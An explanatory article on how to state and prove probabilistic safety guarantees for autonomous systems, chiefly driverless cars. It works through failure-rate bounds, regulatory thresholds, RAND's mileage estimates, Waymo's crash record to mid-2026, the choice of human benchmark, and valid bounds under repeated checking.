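# Probabilistic safety guarantees for fleets of autonomous systems: what can be proved about the risk of failure

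## What a probabilistic safety guarantee states

A probabilistic safety guarantee is a claim that an autonomous system fails less often than a stated limit, made with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. Autonomous systems are machines or programs that act without a person directing each step, such as driverless cars, household robots, drones and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. No one has proved that such a system never fails in the open world, and as companies deploy more of them, even a tiny failure rate will lead to accidents. Private fleets of driverless taxis in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expects between 700,000 and three million in 40 to 80 large cities by 2035, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

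The ideas come from reliability engineering. For a physical part such as a valve, an engineer logs the failures and the hours in service, then divides failures by hours to get a failure rate. Software complicated this because a program fails when it receives an input that its designers handled wrongly, rather than by wearing out. The difficulty became acute in civil aviation in the 1990s, where the tolerable rate of catastrophic failure was so low that no feasible test programme could confirm it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) trace this history in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. They regard driverless cars as a similar problem with an added difficulty, because the cars rely on machine learning for key functions, which undermines the mature methods for verifying conventional software.

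### From proof in every scenario to a bound on the failure rate

Suppose a company wants to put a driverless car on public roads. The strongest safety claim it could hope to prove is that the car is safe in every scenario. A scenario is one course of events that the car may meet, such as an encounter with a cyclist or a whole trip. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) calls this provable deterministic safety. The claim is false if the car fails in even one scenario. Formally, the system S must satisfy the condition "safe" in every scenario s in the environment Env, meaning that no failure such as a collision or a fall occurs.

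Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that establishes properties of systems by mathematical proof, have obtained results of this sort for systems in simple environments. City traffic is harder because the number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the surroundings, and the neural networks in a modern car take a great deal of computation to analyse. Researchers can simplify a proof by making cautious assumptions, but many harmless situations then count as unsafe. He and colleagues know of no driverless car that anyone has shown to be free of crashes in real traffic.

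In practice, developers test a car by driving or simulating it, counting what goes wrong and judging whether the record is good enough. He et al. object that such empirical evaluation offers no provable guarantee. For example, a car whose true rate is one crash per two million miles has about a 61% chance of completing a million miles without a crash, so a clean record of that length does little to distinguish it from a much safer car. Because crashes are rare, nearly all the data that a fleet collects come from uneventful driving and carry little information about crashes.

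He and colleagues argue for a target between these two, which they call provable probabilistic safety. The developer proves that the expected failure rate is below a threshold, then reduces the risk further and proves a lower threshold. The car may still fail in some scenarios, as long as those scenarios are rare enough taken together. Because the target allows some failures, statistics from a sample of scenarios can support the proof. However, the developer must openly accept those failures, and someone has to decide how many are acceptable.

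The idea predates its name, and He et al. cite several earlier works that proposed bounds on the probability of harm, mostly in brief. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, derived a similar pair of conditions from car industry standards. The strict condition is that for every input that meets assumptions A, the output meets guarantees G. Since nobody can prove this for all inputs of a realistic system, Burton uses the kind of criterion that ISO 21448 requires (an international standard on hazards that arise from a vehicle's limited performance rather than from a malfunction). Among the inputs that meet A, weighted by how often they occur, the share whose outputs meet G must reach a minimum. One minus that minimum is, in effect, the threshold of He et al.

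### The formula and its symbols

He and colleagues' condition can take this form:

S, Env ⊨ E[f(s)] < θ, where s follows the distribution P(s)

S is the system and Env is the environment in which it operates. The sign ⊨ means that S and Env together satisfy the statement to its right. P(s) is the scenario distribution, which gives how often each scenario s occurs in that environment. The function f(s) measures the harm in a scenario and equals 0 when nothing goes wrong. E[f(s)] is the expected value of f(s), the average harm weighted by how often each scenario occurs. θ is the risk threshold.

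For simplicity, He and colleagues set f(s) = 1 for every unsafe scenario, which turns the average into a failure rate per scenario. The formula also allows a graded scale. A developer could score a death as 1 and a serious injury as 0.1, and θ would then limit expected harm. Converting a rate per scenario to a rate per mile requires the length of a scenario. If a scenario is a trip and trips average 10 miles, 10⁻⁷ failures per trip equal 10⁻⁸ per mile.

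The failure rate can change greatly when P(s) changes, even if the system stays the same. For example, a car might fail on one in 100 million ordinary trips and one in 100,000 trips in dense fog. If one trip in 1,000 is foggy, ordinary and foggy trips each contribute about 10⁻⁸ to the average, so the failure rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per trip. If the company moves the same car, with the same software, to a coast where one trip in 100 is foggy, the rate rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, more than five times as high.

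Burton states that nobody can fully characterise the distribution of inputs for something as complex as driving, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in operation. He estimates the operational rate by dividing the number of failing inputs by the number tested. This ratio treats all inputs as equally likely, so he wants test inputs that reflect the distribution expected where the system will be used.

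An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. A fleet may meet θ overall even if most of its failures harm pedestrians at night. A guarantee for those pedestrians requires a second claim, with P(s) restricted to scenarios in which pedestrians are present after dark.

### The rate, and confidence in the rate

The formula contains no confidence level. It is either true or false of a given system in a given environment, and a confidence level is needed when someone tries to establish from data that it is true. An example given by He and colleagues comes from the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning. If every scenario in a large enough sample meets some condition, one may conclude, with confidence above 1 − α, that a new scenario violates it with probability below ε. Here ε limits the failure rate and α limits the chance that the sample was misleading.

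People often confuse the bound on the failure rate with the confidence in that bound. If a team has shown with 99.99% confidence that its system fails less than once in 1,000 trips, it has strong evidence for that bound, but the system may still be quite poor. A team with a bound of one in 100 million at 60% confidence may have an excellent car, but only weak evidence that it does.

A confidence level describes the method used to compute a bound. If a team repeatedly collected new data and computed a 95% bound each time, at least 95% of the bounds would be true. To give the probability that one particular bound is true, the team needs a prior, which is the probability it assigned to the claim before seeing the operating data. Either kind of bound is more useful than a plain estimate when failures are rare. Bishop and colleagues point out that dividing failures by demands (occasions on which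 the system must work) gives zero for a system that has not failed yet, which is probably too optimistic.

Another distinction, independent of this one, is between chance in the world and ignorance about the system. Bishop and colleagues argue that probability applies even if the inputs a program has received fully determine whether it fails at a given moment, because it is uncertain which inputs will arrive and which of them would trigger an undiscovered fault. The first uncertainty is chance, and it would remain even if the developer knew the failure rate exactly. The second is ignorance about the system, and therefore about its true failure rate, which evidence can reduce.

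The difference matters in practice for a fleet. If a fleet drives one billion miles at a true rate of 10⁻⁸ failures per mile, the expected number of failures is 10, and if failures are independent, the actual number will be between 5 and 15 about nine times in ten. But if the evidence cannot distinguish a rate of 10⁻⁸ from 10⁻⁹, the expected number could be either 10 or 1. Adding vehicles does not average out this uncertainty, because every car runs the same software and has the same unknown rate.

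### The parts of a complete claim

A company might claim with 95% confidence that release 7 of its driving software causes fewer than one crash with a serious injury per 10 million miles on the mapped streets of one city in all weather except snow. This claim, which someone else can test, assumes that next year's traffic resembles that of the test period and that the company's logs contain every such crash.

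A probabilistic safety guarantee specifies the failure, the unit of exposure, the operating domain, the software version, the threshold, the confidence level and the assumptions. If any of these is missing, two honest people can read the same record and disagree about whether the guarantee held.

A team needs to define failure before it examines the data, or it could exclude an inconvenient crash afterwards. Bishop and colleagues list several candidates: a fatal accident, any accident, a potential accident such as a breach of a set safety margin, or a fault that analysis shows could cause an accident. They write that safety engineers would normally want to count potential accidents. However, statistical work may have to rely on serious accidents, because those are the ones people report and log. The definition also needs a rule for causation. If a claim covers accidents "due to" the driving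 system, someone still has to decide whether a car that brakes hard and gets hit from behind has failed.

Exposure can be measured in miles, hours, trips or tasks. Bishop and colleagues treat each mile or trip as an independent trial with the same chance of a mishap. They accept this model as an approximation when mishaps are rare, although successive miles are not independent.

The operating domain consists of the places, conditions and uses for which the system is approved. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles let the manufacturer set the boundaries, but they list conditions that the vehicle must be able to recognise, including rain, snow, fog, time of day, road category and geographical area. How hard the claim is to support depends largely on how wide the domain is. Bishop and colleagues contrast a self-moving crane in a factory with cars sold to millions of people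 for use on any public road. Inputs outside Burton's assumptions A do not count against the system, so a developer may be tempted to improve the failure rate by narrowing A. The resulting claim can be true but cover little of what customers do with the system.

A software update produces a system that nobody has yet observed in operation, so evidence about the old version applies to the new one only if a further argument supports it. The EU rules do make it possible to sort the evidence by version, because the vehicle must link each recorded event, such as a collision, to the software present when it occurred.

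A guarantee should state its assumptions as precisely as its threshold. An assumption such as "traffic will be similar" is hard to check. If the assumption is instead that "the share of miles driven at night will stay below 30%", a company can easily monitor it and withdraw the guarantee when it no longer holds.

### Thresholds in use

Regulators and researchers have put forward numbers that differ by several orders of magnitude and, more awkwardly, in what they count.

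| Threshold or benchmark | What it counts | Per unit of | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | catastrophic aircraft failures | flight hour | requirement in US and European aviation rules |
| about 10⁻⁸ | road deaths, US average | mile | observed rate, used as a benchmark |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | crashes | "population" | survey result |
| 10⁻⁷ | deaths | hour of operation | indicative example in an EU regulation |

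The aviation limit on the probability of catastrophic failure, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, began as a requirement that such failures be so unlikely that nobody would expect one during the whole operational life of an aircraft type. People who cite the figure tend to omit a caveat that Bishop and colleagues add. For software faults and other design errors, Western aviation regulators ask the manufacturer to show that it followed recognised good practice, but not to demonstrate statistically that the figure holds. The UK's nuclear regulator wants evidence of good production and also independent evidence that includes statistical testing, though usually for single layers of a plant's defences with less extreme targets. So 10⁻⁹ is a long-standing design requirement, not a rate that anyone has measured for aircraft software before certification.

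The human benchmark of about one death per 100 million miles is an average over all American drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. A car that only matched it would be less safe than a sober, attentive driver. Confirming even this modest target through test driving alone would take hundreds of millions of miles.

He and colleagues take 5 × 10⁻⁷ from survey research, in which half of the respondents would accept that level of risk. They give the unit as "per population" and state no period. On one reading, the figure means fatal crashes per inhabitant per year. A country of 100 million people who travel a trillion miles a year would then be allowed 50 fatal crashes a year, or 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per mile, which is about 200 times stricter than the American death rate. The survey is some evidence that the public wants machines to be far safer than human drivers, but an engineer could not use the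 figure in a claim without a clear unit and period.

The EU figure is the closest thing to an official number for driverless vehicles, but it is not binding. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art, where such data exist. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an "indicative" criterion that "could be considered" for market introduction. Manufacturers may use another metric if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. The footnote gives no confidence level for the number, although the application form has an entry for the uncertainty of the validation results.

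Guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) confirms that the regulation prescribes no metric, and lists injury rate, collision rate and energy of impact as alternatives. It also acknowledges that the 10⁻⁷ figure comes from aggregate accident data and does not reflect how competent and careful drivers perform, which manufacturers are expected to consider under the regulation. Adopting 10⁻⁷ without further argument therefore meets only part of what is expected of a manufacturer.

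The regulation is still in force. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026, mainly to add requirements for automated valet parking and to prepare for approving unlimited numbers of vehicles for that use. The amendment did not change the footnote. Other fully automated vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year.

### The global rules of 2026

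On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules take two legal forms because countries belong to two vehicle agreements. Parties to the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to it and voted for the same rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition.

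The rules do not appear to require a numerical measure of safety. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, reported that it prescribes no single metric with a fixed cutoff and relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. In a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the drafts rely on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service more than on pass/fail criteria. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the adopted framework requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and prohibits it from relying on software that modifies itself in real time. The software condition makes statistical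 claims easier to support, since a system that modifies itself on the road has no fixed version to make the claim about.

Three weeks before the vote, the United Kingdom proposed an explanatory text, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the safety level of a competent and careful driver. The text allowed different approaches, some built on a model of a reference driver and others on behaviour, so two manufacturers could arrive at different thresholds for the same streets. The JRC warns that crash statistics are hard to break down to the conditions of one operating domain and that different databases record severity differently, so the data will not easily settle how safe such a driver is.

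National rules may yet be more specific. China is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), and Canada has to write domestic regulations before the framework binds anyone there. The starting date is also unclear. An official of the UN working party told AFP that he expected January 2027, while WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave roughly one month from adoption. For now, it is up to the manufacturer to choose θ and defend that choice.

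### From hours to miles, and from a rate to a number of accidents

To compare the EU figure with the American benchmark, we divide the hourly rate by the average speed, stops included, to get a rate per mile. At 25 miles per hour, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour become 4 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, or one death per 250 million miles, which is two and a half times stricter than the American average. At 50 miles per hour, the same criterion allows one death per 500 million miles. For a shuttle that averages 10 miles per hour, it allows one per 100 million, the same as the American figure. A threshold per hour therefore allows slower vehicles more deaths per mile, and a manufacturer that can choose its unit should have to justify the choice.

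The expected number of failures is the failure rate per mile, λ, multiplied by the number of miles driven, n. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λn). The results below apply these formulas to fleets of different sizes, assuming 10⁻⁸ failures per mile and 12,000 miles per car per year.

| Fleet | Miles per year | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
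|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cars | 1.2 million | 0.012 | 1.2% |
| 10,000 cars | 120 million | 1.2 | 70% |
| about 16,700 cars | 200 million | 2 | 86% |
| 1 million cars | 12 billion | 120 | practically 100% |

Unlike the expected numbers, the percentages depend on failures being independent. A fault shared by the whole fleet can bunch failures together, making years with few failures and years with very many both more likely.

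If the failures in the table are deaths, the fleet in the last row matches the average American driver's death rate. Its operator would still face 120 deaths a year, all involving one product. Under the EU's indicative criterion, the same million cars, at 25 miles per hour, would drive 480 million hours a year and could cause 48 deaths. The current registration limit prevents such totals, since 1,500 vehicles that each run 3,000 hours a year would have an expected 0.45 deaths a year. Exposure on this scale also helps justify the strict aviation threshold. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulate 90 million hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance of at least one catastrophic failure in that time is about 9%, which is roughly consistent with the original phrase about the life of an aircraft type.

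A guarantee can also state the probability of an outcome over a limited period. Bishop and colleagues suggest claims such as a 90% probability that a fleet will get through the next year without an accident caused by its self-driving functions. This probability combines the uncertainty from chance and from not knowing the accident rate into a single figure that an insurer or a regulator can use. If the rate were known exactly, a fleet of 100 cars would need fewer than about 9 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per mile to meet that target, and a fleet of a million would need fewer than about 9 × 10⁻¹².

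## Bounding the failure rate from operating records

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a failure, and its owner wants to know the highest failure rate compatible with this record. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of a clean record is e^(−λn), which shrinks as λ rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of λ at which this chance is exactly 5%. At any higher rate, the fleet would have had a more than 95% chance of at least one failure in those n miles.

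For any confidence level C, we set e^(−λn) equal to 1 − C and solve for λ:

upper bound = −ln(1 − C) / n

If a fleet has had no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate at 95% confidence is 3.00 divided by the miles driven. A million miles without a failure therefore supports a claim of fewer than three failures per million miles. The numerator is 4.61 at 99% confidence and 0.69 at 50%, so bounds computed from the same record can differ by a factor of more than six.

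### Records that contain failures

Most long records contain some failures. With k failures in n miles, we look for the rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer is 1 − C. Smaller counts belong in the sum because they would have been even better evidence of a low rate. Writing μ for the expected number of failures, λn, the condition is

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + … + μᵏ/k!) = 1 − C

For one failure at 95% confidence this becomes e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.05. The numerical solution is μ = 4.74, and dividing by n gives a bound of 4.74/n. The bound is 6.30/n for two failures and 7.75/n for three. It is always higher than the plain estimate k/n, but the ratio between them falls as failures accumulate, from almost five with one failure to about two and a half with three.

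The formula needs a complete count of failures, and it does not hold if failures share a cause. If the rate varies with the weather or time of day, the bound applies to the average over the miles the fleet drove.

### The miles needed to match or beat human drivers

The best-known application is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the American research institute RAND. It calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The answer is 3.00 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, or 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are far more common than deaths, so the same fleet could show with the same confidence that its injury rate is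 no higher than the human rate after 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take about two months.

A single death raises the requirement considerably. The last column below extends RAND's calculation to records that contain deaths.

| Deaths in the record | 95% upper bound | Miles needed to bring the bound down to 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 435 million |
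| 2 | 6.30/n | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 711 million |

Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers by some modest margin takes much more driving. Kalra and Paddock use this formula:

n = λ₁ × [(z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

Here λ₀ is the human rate, λ₁ is the fleet's true rate, and z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The value of z₂ depends on the power of the test, which is the chance that the data will show a fleet is better when it really is. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.842. The formula squares the difference between the two rates, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the miles required.

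If the fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, the formula requires about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years of driving by the 100 test cars. If a 50% chance of missing the improvement is acceptable, 5 billion miles are enough. For a fleet that is only 5% better, Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles and nearly 10,000 years, which they call "almost ludicrous".

The formula relies on an approximation that they recommend only when the expected number of failures exceeds 30, so it is unreliable for very safe fleets. For a fleet with a fatality rate 80% below that of human drivers, it gives 177 million miles. That must be too low, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact Poisson calculation shows that such a fleet would have an 87% chance of having no more than two deaths in 578 million miles, which would be enough to show with 95% confidence that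 it is safer than human drivers.

RAND's timescales also assume a small fleet. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, drives more than four million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, although 11 billion would still take half a century. But Waymo collects these miles in service, when the public is already exposed to whatever risk the cars carry. Larger fleets therefore have not overturned RAND's conclusion that nobody can demonstrate safety before release by accumulating miles.

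### Why testing cannot establish one failure in a billion hours

In 1993 two papers reached a similar conclusion for computers that fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

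These figures treat the program as a black box that never changes. In practice programmers fix each fault they find, and reliability growth models try to predict the repaired program's reliability from the pattern of earlier failures. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment in which a program's chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the program ran ten times a second, the flight requirement would allow a failure probability of only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On the fitted trend, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet that requirement, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

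Systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the required testing falls to 1.3 years. Flight control doesn't qualify because it handles ten or more inputs a second, and neither does driving software, which also has to react continuously.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why repairs bring diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so programmers remove those early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing one improves reliability less. In their data from a military-style command and control system, after 40 failures total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite a study of large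 systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair. They conclude that the failure record contains too little information, and that no refinement of the models can overcome this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of safety software but describes very high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate that way.

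Car fleets can accumulate operating hours much faster than aircraft fleets. Bounding the failure rate at 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion failure-free hours. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years, while a million cars that together drive 480 million hours a year would need a little over six. But the software would have to stay the same throughout, which no developer would want, and the evidence would arrive long after the decision to sell the cars.

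### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo has the richest public record for driverless cars. Its safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026. For each type of crash, the company compares its rate with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways from both. Crashes involving a Waymo car count regardless of who was at fault.

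Waymo calculates its 95% intervals with the exact Poisson method described above, except that it splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit. The table applies this method to the crash counts that Waymo's percentages imply.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes (implied) | Waymo rate per million miles, with 95% interval | Human benchmark | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
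| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.032) | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The intervals for the reductions treat the human benchmark as exact. Ignoring the benchmark's sampling error makes little difference. Waymo shows that once the human data exceed about 100 million miles, adding more hardly changes the interval, because nearly all of the statistical uncertainty comes from the smaller amount of data from its own fleet.

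On these figures, chance can't explain the gap between Waymo's rate of serious crashes and the benchmark. The estimate rests on three crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The rise in the published reduction from 94% in June to 95% in September therefore means very little.

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none in any of these cities. Such a clean record can mislead. The zero-failure bound on each city's crash rate is above zero, so the true reduction may be smaller than 100%.

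| City | Miles without a serious crash | 95% upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles the bound is well below the benchmark. The Austin result is borderline, and with Waymo's two-sided method the upper limit rises to about 0.175, just above the human rate. In Atlanta a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of driving the same distance without a serious crash.

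All these figures pool miles driven under many software releases, so they describe Waymo's past driving on average and not its current release.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not give a separate rate for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. Its category of serious injury or worse includes fatal crashes and contains three crashes in total, so at most three were fatal, regardless of fault. The category leaves out crashes for which Waymo has not obtained the police report, so this limit assumes that none of them was fatal.

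| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

All of these bounds are above RAND's benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With no deaths, the fleet would be about four million miles, or about a week of driving, short of RAND's target. With one death, it would need roughly 160 million more miles without another.

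Waymo's driving record does not yet establish, at 95% confidence, that its cars kill fewer people per mile than the average American driver, though they may well do so. A fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes would probably also have fewer fatal ones, but that inference depends on the share of serious crashes that are fatal, which may differ between robotaxis and human drivers. Waymo also offers evidence from simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

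The comparison is also rough. RAND's figure counts people killed in all kinds of motor vehicle on all American roads, including freeways and country roads, while Waymo's counts its own cars in fatal crashes on city streets. A proper benchmark would count human-driven cars in fatal crashes on the same streets. Waymo says it has published such benchmarks and will use them when it has driven far enough.

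### What goes into the human benchmark

The Poisson interval accounts only for chance variation in the event count. Errors in the benchmark are a separate source of uncertainty, and they may now matter more for common outcomes such as injuries.

Many drivers never report their crashes to the police, whereas robotaxi companies must report theirs to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Waymo adjusts its injury benchmark for this by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would fall from 82% to 74%. The 32% estimate is uncertain. RAND used an older estimate of 25%, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities and that it has no simple way to put a confidence interval on the national figure.

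In a post of 24 September 2026, Waymo says that "at least 841 people" avoided injury. The 841 is the difference between the crashes expected of human drivers and the crashes Waymo had, and it would be nearer 510 without a correction for unreported human crashes. The estimate of 841 is reasonable, but the data don't justify "at least". Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

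A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, accounted for underreporting by filtering the crashes of automated vehicles. The researchers read the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains. For example, they counted a crash that set off an airbag, but not one in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged met this standard.

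Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. The exact Poisson interval for 64 crashes puts the reduction between about 60% and 76%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure. This is some reassurance that the result is not produced by the company's choice of method. However, the study is not wholly independent, because it relied on mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily. Other companies publish no comparable mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a rate for them.

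Austin was the exception, with a crash rate 4% above the human one. Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024, and IIHS describes the sample as relatively small. For example, if Waymo had three crashes over a distance in which human drivers would also have had three, the 95% interval would run from a fifth of the human rate to almost three times it. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark. Injury crashes are a different outcome from the one IIHS measured, but the later result gives no sign that Austin is unusually difficult for the cars.

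The San Francisco results are harder to explain, because IIHS found a reduction of 35% while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures count different crashes over different periods, and the human drivers used for comparison may also have driven in different places. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and crash rates are generally higher in dense districts. Its benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.49 for Los Angeles. The weighting makes sense in principle, since a taxi fleet does spend its time downtown, but a large part of Waymo's San Francisco result may depend on it.

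All of these comparisons are limited by road type and crash speed. Waymo did not drive on interstates or freeways during the IIHS study period, and those roads account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The city record therefore contains little evidence about crashes at freeway speed, where the forces are much greater. In addition, 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported to the federal agency changed the speed of either vehicle by less than one mile per hour. Counting every such contact would make the fleet look much worse than human drivers, who rarely report collisions that minor.

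The Philadelphia Inquirer also notes that robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Waymo accepts that this explains part of the benefit, but replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. That seems a good answer for injuries in general, but it can't resolve the question for deaths.

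The comparison also depends on which drivers are included. Waymo's benchmark, like the national death rate, covers all drivers, in cars of every age. This is the right comparison for estimating how robotaxis change the total number of crashes, but it is too lenient for a rule based on a competent and careful driver. Waymo would like a crash benchmark for unimpaired drivers, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Insurance data allow a partial check, based on car age. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

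The fair human benchmark for a fleet's crash rate is crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile, because a fleet counts each of its own cars that crashes. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, and police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the crash rate would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous relative to human drivers as it is.

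### Checking the record more than once

A 95% bound is valid if the length of the record does not depend on what happened in it. Companies, however, see their results as the miles accumulate. Waymo published its comparison at 170 million miles and again, in June 2026, at more than 220 million, before the September update. If a company can check as often as it likes and announce success the first time the bound looks good enough, the chance that the bound is wrong can exceed 5%.

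Suppose a fleet's true death rate is exactly 1.09 per 100 million miles, so any claim that its rate is lower is false. The company checks the bound every day. It can make the false claim at 275 million miles if there have been no deaths, which has a probability of 5%. If there has been one death by then, the company can keep driving and make the claim at 435 million miles if there are no more deaths. This adds 2.6 percentage points to the probability of a false claim. The next opportunities come at 578 and 711 million miles.

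| Company keeps checking until | Chance of a false claim by then |
|---|---|
| 275 million miles | 5.0% |
| 435 million miles | 7.6% |
| 578 million miles | 9.4% |
| 711 million miles | 10.8% |

By the last row, the risk of error is more than double the stated 5%. If the company never stops checking, the chance that the bound will at some point be wrong approaches 100%, though very slowly.

One remedy is to fix the mileage in advance and draw a conclusion only when the fleet reaches it. Waymo's plan for fatal crashes does this, provided that the starting point depends on miles driven and not on the number of fatal crashes recorded so far. But a regulator can hardly ignore a fleet's record for years while waiting for it to reach that mileage.

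Time-uniform confidence bounds allow checking at any moment. They come from the mathematics of betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds against the claim that the failure rate is λ₀ or higher. If she bets on a lower rate λ₁, then after n miles and k failures she has

(λ₁/λ₀)ᵏ × e^((λ₀ − λ₁)n) dollars

Miles without a failure increase her money and each failure reduces it. If the true rate is λ₀, the odds are fair and she will have $1 on average, however long she plays. If the true rate is higher, her average is lower. In either case, a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. So if she does reach $20, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ₀, however often anyone checked the results.

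If she bets on half the human death rate, each death halves her money. She reaches $20 after 550 million miles without a death, and each death adds 127 million miles. With three deaths she needs about 930 million miles, compared with 711 million for a bound that is valid only if the data are checked once. If she instead bets on a rate of zero, she reaches $20 after 275 million miles, as in RAND's calculation, but the first death leaves her with nothing. RAND's test therefore stays valid under repeated checking as long as the company permanently gives up its claim after the first death.

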